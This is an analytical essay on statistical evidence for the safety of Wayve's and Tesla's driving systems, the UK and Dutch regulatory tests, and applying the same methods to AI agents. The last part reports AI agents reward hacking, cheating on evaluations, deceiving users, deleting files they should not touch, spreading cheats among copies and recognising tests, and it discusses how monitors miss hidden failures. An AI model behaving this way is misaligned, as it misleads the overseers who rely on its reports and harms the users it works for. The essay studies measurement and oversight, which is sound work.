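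Near-collisions would give more precise results. If Wayve's cars brake hard as often as Tesla's FSD does off the highway in North America, they will do so about 1,370 times, enough to estimate the rate to within 5%. At FSD's rate of automatic emergency braking, they would have only about 19 activations, enough to estimate that rate to within 45%. Uber could record hard braking in the same way for its human drivers on similar London trips, providing an unusually close baseline. The comparison would still need evidence that hard braking carries the same collision risk for Wayve's cars as for the human drivers.

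The trial can also measure how often situations arise in London. A situation that arises once every 5,000 miles would appear about 90 times in the year, but one that arises once every million miles has a 64% chance of never appearing. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir says the immediate value of the supervised stage is the safety evidence it can generate, particularly around pedestrians and cyclists.

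### The UK legal test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The act also calls for a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to be safer with them than without. Nordqvist reports that the government plans to implement the wider framework in the second half of 2027.

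The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains a draft of the principles. The draft sets the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver, which the government considers safer than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that a draft UN regulation on automated driving also uses the careful and competent standard.

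The ten draft principles describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. They contain no collision rate, required mileage or confidence level. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early deployments would be too small to produce statistically significant results. The London calculation supports that conclusion. The government's other reasons against a target are that road types differ, police data is unreliable in some regions, and collision figures arrive only after a vehicle is on the road.

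Developers can submit evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but the draft doesn't specify how much of each is enough. The UN regulation, expected in early 2027 if countries adopt it, would also require a safety case and an evaluation of the developer's test methods.

This approach allows officials to judge a small developer before it has driven hundreds of millions of miles. It relies on the government's assumption that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who noticed cyclists during a driving test will also notice a pedestrian in fancy dress, but nobody can assume that about a neural network. Even a thousand 15-mile examinations without a serious fault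 would only put an upper bound of 200 per million miles on the rate of such faults.

The tenth principle covers any comparison with human drivers. The comparison must use data from similar places and circumstances, and must represent British drivers who are sober, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics don't provide this demanding baseline. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive 10% of miles and have 40% of collisions. Everyone else then has a collision rate of 0.6 / 0.9, or 67% of the average, so a system with a third fewer collisions than average is only as good as a careful driver. Showing that a system matches this baseline also takes 50% more collision-free miles than showing that it matches the average.

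The tenth principle also limits the use of American results. The government cites Waymo's 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but cautions that results may differ for other operators and for British deployments. The London Assembly Transport Committee is more doubtful. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), it says it is "unconvinced" that operators' results from US cities will carry over to London's complex roads. TfL must consent before any driverless taxi service can get a permit in London, and it has yet to publish its own guidance on how it will decide.

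### Wayve in Nissan cars

Wayve could soon have far more miles, because Nissan plans to use Wayve's network in the next generation of ProPILOT, starting in Japan with the Elgrand minivan in the year ending March 2028. Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next generation driver assistance technology* says other markets, including North America, will follow. Ziegler's *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++* (2026) reports that Japanese carmakers call such systems "Level 2++". SAE's standard has no such level, and at Level 2 the owner has to supervise.

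If 100,000 owners each used the system for 3,000 miles a year, they would drive 300 million miles, a distance that would take the London fleet 667 years. At the rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe, they would have about 86 major collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 21%. But the estimate would have the same problems as Tesla's. Owners would choose when to switch the system on and would prevent some of its crashes, and Wayve would keep retraining the network.

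Nissan is adding another safeguard, which would make the collision record even harder to interpret. CleanTechnica's *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025) says the car will combine Wayve's software with Nissan's Ground Truth Perception, which uses lidar and is meant to help avoid collisions. Suppose the network alone would crash once every 10,000 miles, Nissan's system prevents 90% of those crashes, and the driver prevents 98% of the rest. The record would show one collision per 5 million miles, but a robotaxi using the same network without either safeguard would crash 500 times as often.

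Nissan could reduce this uncertainty by logging every time its system overrides the network. Those overrides would be easier to interpret than human takeovers because the system would apply the same threshold each time. Engineers would still have to identify the false alarms.

Nissan also has to judge Wayve's argument before it has any customer data. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that Wayve's system is the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT* (Leggett, 2026) reports that Valeo will be the main system supplier, so the evidence may be spread across several companies once the cars are on sale. Wayve will need a contractual right to each car's mileage, collision data and software version. To use those miles to argue that a London robotaxi is safe, it would also have to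 show that a network driving Elgrands in Japan behaves the same way in a different car with different sensors.

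## Judging the whole file: the Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla needed a public authority's approval before European owners could use FSD (Supervised). The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of testing, and other EU countries have since relied on its decision.

### What Article 39 requires

In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle, so an authority first checks the design against the regulations. Article 39 of the type-approval regulation covers new technology that doesn't fit those regulations. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of RDW slides, lists the article's three conditions. The manufacturer must explain why its technology is incompatible with a rule, describe measures that ensure "at least an equivalent level of safety" to what the rule provides, and supply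 test results that prove it. According to the RDW, Ford used the same article to get approval for hands-free motorway driving.

Article 39 requires a comparison with the safety that the waived rule provides, not with the safety of manual driving. Suppose people driving manually have 0.28 major collisions per million miles, FSD with its exemptions has 0.20, and the same software without the exemptions would have 0.15. FSD would have almost 30% fewer major collisions than manual driving but a third more than the version that followed the rules, so it would fail the Article 39 test.

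Tesla's file doesn't include this comparison. Its baselines are all manual driving, and it has no group of cars using a driver-assistance system that meets the rules.

### Five exemptions and the evidence for them

Tesla asked for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171. Two of them concern hands-on requests, the prompts for the driver to hold the wheel.

| Exemption | Main evidence from Tesla | Evidence that would test it directly |
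|---|---|---|
| 1. Start maneuvers by itself on highways, and omit hands-on requests while the camera can see the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions in lane changes and 67% fewer fatigue events than in manual driving | Takeover times and collisions for the same software with and without the requests |
| 2. Do the same on other roads | 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than in manual driving | The same comparison on city streets |
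| 3. Start maneuvers even when the driver seems inattentive | Attention warnings before only 2.5% of lane changes | Collisions and near-collisions in that 2.5% |
| 4. Corner harder than the rules allow | 55 to 75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving | What happened in the corners that FSD took above the limit |
| 5. Exceed the detected speed limit | No faster than the median nearby vehicle in 98% of high-speed samples | Collision rates above and below the limit in similar traffic |

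The evidence for the third exemption comes closest to what an assessor needs. Tesla counted 513 million lane changes, and FSD made 2.5% of them, about 12.8 million, soon after a warning. At the rate Tesla gives for highway lane changes, these would include 0.6 minor collisions. If inattention made collisions ten times as likely, there would be about six, enough for Tesla to detect the difference. But Tesla doesn't report the outcomes of these lane changes, only how rare they are.

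The argument for the fourth exemption has a similar gap. Tesla argues that FSD seldom corners at 3 m/s² or more, and does so much less often than people do. That suggests the car rarely needs the exemption, but it doesn't establish that cornering above the limit is safe.

For the fifth, Tesla sampled only moments when the car could detect another vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. The sample therefore leaves out speeding on an empty road, where there is no traffic to keep up with.

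### What the RDW did

In June the RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. They checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and the RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The assessment also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD.

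This is much more scrutiny than a regulator could give by reading Tesla's file. But even if FSD had no major collisions over the 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles), the 95% upper limit on its collision rate would be 2.7 per million miles, more than nine times the rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe. Even if the car passed all 1,000 test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as one run in 330, by the rule of three. The RDW can't have established equivalent safety from crash counts on European roads, so its conclusion must depend mainly on unpublished results about how the car behaved in tests and how well the driver monitoring worked.

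North American crash counts can't supply the missing evidence if the RDW is right about the software. When it announced the approval, the RDW wrote that the American version of FSD is "NOT comparable" to the European one, and all the FSD miles in Tesla's main collision study are North American. The RDW doesn't explain how the versions differ, and the difference may matter little for crashes. But an assessor who sets aside American crash investigations because the software is different must also discount the American collision rates.

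The RDW compared FSD test vehicles with recent Tesla models that lacked FSD and met European rules. It doesn't specify whether people drove those cars by hand or with Autopilot. A comparison with Autopilot would have been closer to the one Article 39 requires. In April the RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only "at least as safe". Article 39 requires only the weaker claim, but the RDW has published no figures for either claim.

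The RDW says it can't always release details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Hesse (2026) reports in *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* that on September 1 Tesla published some of the documents it had submitted in early April. Outsiders can now check Tesla's arithmetic, but they still can't see the RDW's test results or its review of the statistics.

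### Did the RDW rely on Tesla's figures?

On June 15 Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety figures that researchers call misleading, as Stan (2026) describes in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. The figures included the sevenfold comparison with the average American driver. The next day, Dutch transport minister Vincent Karremans told parliament that the statistics were open to question but were not the basis for the approval, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD*.

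The RDW told Reuters that it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. This is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which it refers to "the Tesla data used by the RDW" and says only that it did not rely solely on the manufacturer. Most likely, the RDW disregarded Tesla's promotional figures but used the test data it had audited. That would be sensible, and the RDW could confirm it by listing the data sets behind its decision.

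EVXL also reports that the minister cited 24 million miles in the Netherlands without a noteworthy incident, and criticises the gap between that and Tesla's figure of about 15 million. The gap seems to be a mix-up of units, because the RDW's page gives 24 million kilometres, which is about 15 million miles. A bigger problem is that the RDW reports no "relevant incidents" but doesn't define "relevant", so its count of zero can't be used in a calculation. Tesla North lists three collisions over nearly the same period and distance.

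### The safety council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent the RDW nine questions six days after the approval. Public statements answer only some of the main ones in ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026):

| Question | Public answer so far |
|---|---|
| Does FSD add safety beyond the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires? | The RDW says correct use makes a positive contribution, but gives no figures |
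| Can the monitor tell that a driver is holding a phone? | The RDW says sensors check the eyes and whether the hands are available, but gives no accuracy |
| Did testing cover other member states? | Tesla lists test miles in Germany, Spain, France, Italy and Finland as well as the Netherlands |
| Did testing cover driving at night? | Tesla's fixed routes did, with 98.8% of tests passed; the RDW doesn't mention it |
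| How will the RDW monitor the system in use? | Tesla must report monthly instead of yearly |
| How did the RDW address the US investigations? | It says the versions differ, but not whether the European one has the same faults |
| How did it assess overreliance over weeks and months? | It cites continuous monitoring of the driver, but no long-term results |

The last question matters most because the RDW's claim is about people who use the system correctly, and tests with professional drivers can't show how owners' attention changes over months of use.

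In June the council wrote to transport ministers across the EU, asking them not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered the council's questions and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads (ETSC, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”*, 2026). It cited a finding by American crash investigators that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", and footage of Teslas crossing solid lane lines in the Netherlands. The finding comes from an investigation of two fatal crashes, and the research the council cites on safety benefits covered much simpler systems than FSD, so neither is strong evidence that FSD is dangerous. The council's better argument is that Article 39 requires Tesla to prove equivalence, and the public hasn't seen that proof.

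### Collisions among European customers

European customers have since supplied some of the missing evidence. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reports figures that Tesla posted on X for April 10 to July 26. On highways, FSD had no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 in 429.3 million. At the manual rate, FSD would have had

41.9 × 88 / 429.3 = 8.6 collisions

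The chance of seeing none would be e^(−8.6), or about 1 in 5,400. Allowing for uncertainty in the manual rate raises it to about 1 in 3,600, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

zecar reports a claimed 8.5-fold safety margin on highways. Dividing by zero collisions gives no ratio, so Tesla seems to have used one collision in place of none. The data support a 95% lower limit of about 2.9, because the rule of three allows up to 3 expected collisions where the manual rate predicts 8.6.

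The highway count didn't stay at zero. Alvarez gives totals up to August 24, and subtracting the July totals isolates the last four weeks:

| Period | Road | FSD collisions / million km | Expected at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 to July 26 | Highway | 0 / 41.9 | 8.6 |
| April 10 to July 26 | Other | 6 / 23.8 | 17.0 |
| July 27 to August 24 | Highway | 3 / 23.6 | 7.8 |
| July 27 to August 24 | Other | 3 / 12.8 | 7.7 |

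FSD had 4.3 times fewer collisions than expected in the first period and 2.6 times fewer in the second. With only twelve collisions in total, chance would produce a drop at least this large more than a quarter of the time, so the drop isn't evidence that FSD got worse.

The manual figures are odder because the highway collision rate was 61% higher in the last four weeks than before, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Holiday traffic might explain it, or Tesla may have added or reclassified older collisions after July. In that case, some of FSD's three highway collisions may also have happened during the period for which none were reported. Tesla could resolve this by publishing the date of each collision.

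Selection is still possible, because FSD drove only 9% of the highway distance up to July. Suppose a fifth of manual highway kilometres were ten times as dangerous as the rest, perhaps because of storms or roadworks, and owners never used FSD on them. Selection alone would then make FSD look 2.8 times as safe as manual driving, which is almost the lower limit. Owners are unlikely to avoid danger that perfectly, so FSD probably prevents some highway collisions, though it is unclear how many.

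Collision counts are much less useful without the distances driven. In *150 vs. 1*, Matta reports one collision with FSD and 150 with manual driving off the highway in Belgium. Across the five countries, people drove about 20 times as far manually as with FSD on such roads. If Belgium was similar, the one FSD collision should be compared with the seven or eight expected at the manual rate, rather than with 150.

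The RDW's monthly reports are a sensible safeguard, but they can reveal only large changes in the collision rate. By late August, European owners were driving about a million kilometres a day with FSD. At the collision rate so far, the expected number of collisions is 3.5 a month, and a month would need at least eight to stand out. A single month would reach eight only about 40% of the time if the true rate doubled, and about 90% of the time if FSD became as dangerous as manual driving.

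### From one approval to an EU vote

By late November nearly a dozen countries had followed the Dutch, including Italy, the most populous, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EVXL notes that the early approvals relied on the Dutch certificate instead of new national tests. A mistake by the RDW would therefore affect them all, so the approvals shouldn't count as separate findings that FSD is safe.

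EU-wide approval requires votes in favor from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the European Commission has moved the committee's next meeting from December 1 to December 15. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and would be acting on a single national approval. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would also cancel the national approvals.

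France first opposed the system over speeding and driver monitoring, then said in September that it would run its own tests. On December 4 its transport minister announced that France would vote in favour. By then Tesla had tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November the RDW approved a lower cap on how far the car may exceed the speed limit. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h, which cuts the braking distance by 46%.

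The new cap weakens part of Tesla's case for the exemptions, because Tesla has now bound an end-to-end system to a specific speed limit. Gouweleeuw and Mostert write that such systems "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits", and Tesla makes a similar argument.

It also means that the committee will vote on a somewhat different product from the one in the data, since customers drove all 102 million kilometres before the speed cap changed. Lower speeds and stricter monitoring should make the car safer. But Tesla defended the fifth exemption partly by arguing that driving much slower than other traffic is risky, so the company should check the collision rate since November. More changes may follow, as Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed further safety requirements before any EU-wide approval.

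### The American alternative

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards. It has two open investigations into FSD, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and the other into crashes in fog and glare. Owners can still use FSD while these investigations continue.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. A car stopped in traffic can be dangerous without hitting anything, and tests of whether it brakes in time would miss that danger.

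American regulation lets a developer collect billions of miles quickly but doesn't require the developer to prove anything with them. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, who urged NHTSA in June to require mileage reports, also asked whether the agency had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the crash data behind them. They wanted an answer by July 7, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the senators' letter. European authorities, by contrast, examine a system before launch, but no independent European body investigates its crashes afterwards, according to the ETSC letter.

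When evidence is limited, the American approach risks leaving a dangerous system on the road, while the European approach risks delaying a safe one. Tesla argues that delay leads to deaths, and Alvarez presents that argument alongside the 19,400 deaths on EU roads in 2025. FSD could prevent only a tiny share of those deaths. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 223 major collisions a month in Europe. If owners used FSD for 7% of their driving, as in the first five countries, and it halved the collision rate during that driving, it would prevent about eight of these collisions a month, most of which would not have been fatal.

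## Applying the method to general AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending email. Developers already have records of millions of such actions, so in principle they could use them to argue that their agents are safe, as Tesla does with miles driven.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose applying the method to general AI agents. They begin with California's disengagement reports for December 2017 to November 2019, in which Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58. But Waymo had the lower rate, at 0.08 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.59 for Zoox. They argue that the same statistics would work for agents if developers logged exposure and software version with every failure. No public repository of agent failures does this yet.

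*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) casts more doubt on borrowing from older industries. Traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, a stable design and known failure modes, and AI agents have none of these. The paper still lists field data as one kind of evidence. FSD has no stable design either, so the objection doesn't rule out a statistical argument, but each step of that argument is harder for agents.

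### Choosing a unit of exposure

A mile on a given road is roughly the same job for any driver, but agents have no comparable unit of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops. At the 99.9th percentile, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

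The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a new release makes more tool calls (single actions such as running a command) but finishes faster:

| | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 1 million | |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 60 million | |
| Hours of work | 100,000 | 50,000 | |
| Harmful actions | 100 | 150 | |
| Harmful actions per million tasks | 100 | 150 | Up 50% |
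| Harmful actions per million tool calls | 5 | 2.5 | Down 50% |
| Harmful actions per 1,000 hours | 1 | 3 | Tripled |

If the tasks are the same, the first rate is the one that matters to users, so the new release is worse. A developer should choose the unit before seeing the results, and an assessor should ask for all three rates.

Developers can't always choose what to count, though. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link requests from customers who build their own agents on its models. For those agents it counts single tool calls, which can't reveal a harmful sequence of actions that are each ordinary.

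Most agent tool calls are also low-risk. In a sample of 998,481 calls, Anthropic estimates that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A million calls without harm would include about 8,000 irreversible ones, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 2,700 on the rate of harm among irreversible calls. If customers moved to riskier work, the rate of harm per call could rise even if the model stayed the same, just as more city driving raises FSD's collision rate.

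### Failures that nobody notices

An agent may delete the wrong records or report a test it never ran without leaving an obvious sign, whereas a collision that deploys an airbag is hard for the people in the car to miss.

Write n for the number of tasks and d for the share of failures that monitoring detects. If monitoring finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

3 / (d × n)

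With 3 million clean tasks and perfect detection, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per million tasks. If monitoring detects only a tenth of failures, the limit rises to one per 100,000, and the developer would need 30 million clean tasks to bring it back to one per million.

A developer can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 20 of 200, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 15%. At the lower end, 3 million clean tasks support an upper limit of only about one failure per 62,000 tasks.

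*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a related approach to reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it satisfies a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. Human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting this, so the benchmark builds opportunities for detectable cheating into coding tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one. However, these planted opportunities may be easier to detect than the ones agents find for themselves.

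Concealment makes d especially hard to estimate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and did something deceptive. The catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered, so it omits any that agents successfully concealed.

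OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with another model. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the most common kinds of misbehavior each affect less than 1% of traffic, that no sabotage or scheming has appeared in real use, and that less than 0.1% of activity goes unmonitored. The last figure measures only how much activity is monitored, and a monitor could read every action and still miss most of the sabotage. In comments on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's own account, an author describes the main problem as an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it; in the second case, the agent's failure looks like a success.

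Public incident collections can't fill the gap because they have no exposure figures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 unverified user reports and rates 121 of them severe, but nobody knows the total number of tasks they came from. The share of incidents with real consequences also varies with how they were found. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), 44 of 56 incidents found in ordinary use had real consequences, compared with 2 of 164 that researchers disclosed responsibly. A rise in reports could simply mean that more researchers were looking.

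### Baselines and user approval

Police and insurers record human car crashes, but few employers record how often an engineer deletes the wrong database or an assistant emails the wrong client. There is therefore usually no human rate to compare with an agent's failure rate, and measuring one would take a lot of work. If people make a damaging mistake once in 10,000 tasks, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 960,000 tasks. At an hour per task, that is roughly 500 years of work for one person.

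A developer can use the previous release as the baseline instead, but that shows only whether the new release is better or worse. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends counting the most serious failures separately and tolerating none. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to block an action, but a count of zero can't support any claim about the future without n and d.

User approval creates the same difficulty as a supervising driver, because the failures people prevent don't count as failures in the record. Claude Code asks before each action by default, and users approve 93% of its requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Suppose users refuse 70,000 of a million requests, one in 1,000 of those refusals prevents damage, and ten harmful actions get through. The agent proposed 80 harmful actions, but the record shows only ten failures. A high approval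 rate could mean that the agent is careful or that users have stopped reading its requests, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Interruptions of AI agents are just as ambiguous as FSD disengagements. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for interventions per task and per step, but neither formula measures how many interventions prevented harm. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupted Claude Code, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

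Supervision also changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. Interruptions rise over a similar span, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this increase as a sign of active monitoring. But experienced users check fewer actions in advance, so they have more left to interrupt, and the figures don't show what share of harmful actions they catch. A developer could measure that share by rerunning the same tasks in a sealed test environment with nobody approving anything.

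### Replaying real use with a new release

Agent developers can rerun a task far more easily than carmakers can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reruns to forecast how an unreleased model would behave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and used an AI grader to count misbehavior. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the misbehavior rate with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

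Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It did not beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, mainly because many of the rates hardly changed.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. The typical change in rates was larger over one release's life than between releases, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that. Logging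 only the model's name would therefore miss important changes.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Using about 120,000 internal coding sessions, OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original code and past results. A judge model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. This is encouraging, but a simulation can look real without predicting rare failures. The bank Nubank also tests customer-service agents with simulated tools, but *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) acknowledges that real side effects remain untested.

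### Attackers, copies and recognized tests

Some users work hard to make an AI model fail, whereas few people on the road try to make a car crash. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models. One set of results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. The 1,179 who succeeded at least once had 157,308 successes in total, an average of 133 each. A constant failure rate is a poor model of such attacks, because an agent could go months without failing until somebody finds a working attack and shares it.

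Copies of an agent can also fail together. Like cars on the same release, they share weights, but they may also read each other's work. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although they rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Such clusters of failures make a clean record weaker evidence of safety, as they do for cars. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates when one copy checks another, because both may miss the same error.

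Finally, a model may recognize a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether its own recorded sessions came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. This doesn't prove that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. But if a model did, and it recognized 99% of tests, only 30,000 of 3 million clean test tasks would be informative, and the limit on the failure rate would be one per 10,000. Replayed conversations reduce this problem, since signs of test awareness in them stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

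### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Even a perfect replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures before any appear. Its method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous answer on the next.

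For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = a·ψ + b

Extreme value theory, which also underlies crash estimates from near-collisions, gives reasons to expect such a line among the highest scores. Extending it to a share of 1/n predicts the most dangerous prompt among n. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fit puts the worst prompt in 100 at a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the worst in 1,000 at one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then divides −ln p by 1.5:

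| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

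They also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of its highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what an agent with real tools would do.

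This approach has an advantage over using near-collisions, because p is the probability of the failure itself and needs no conversion. Testers also can't put a car through exactly the same encounter on a real road 10,000 times. But most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to calculate but may miss other harmful answers. The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The larger samples used to check the forecasts were also generated prompts rather than real use.

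Later methods estimate the probability of rare behavior in other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights the results to match the original. For a given prompt, it can estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) move step by step towards prompts that cause more extreme behavior. If a tenth of prompts pass each of four steps, the final behavior has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to study excessively long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, though, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities don't estimate how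 often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Failure rates high enough to measure

Many agent failures are common enough to measure directly, without extrapolation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using.

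If runs were independent, estimating the highest cheating rate to within 20% would take about 57 runs, and the lowest about 12,000. Even 12,000 is small compared with the hundreds of millions of miles needed to estimate the rate of airbag collisions. A developer whose agent cheats in 0.8% of runs doesn't need the rule of three, because they can count the failures and fix them.

But the runs aren't independent. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. More repeats would make the rates more precise for those scenarios but wouldn't show how agents behave elsewhere. Tesla's repeated drives on six European routes have the same weakness. The 0.8% is also an average across scenarios that Gray Swan chose, not the share of customers' tasks in which the model cheats. To estimate that share, a developer would have to check a random sample of real tasks closely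 enough to catch cheating.
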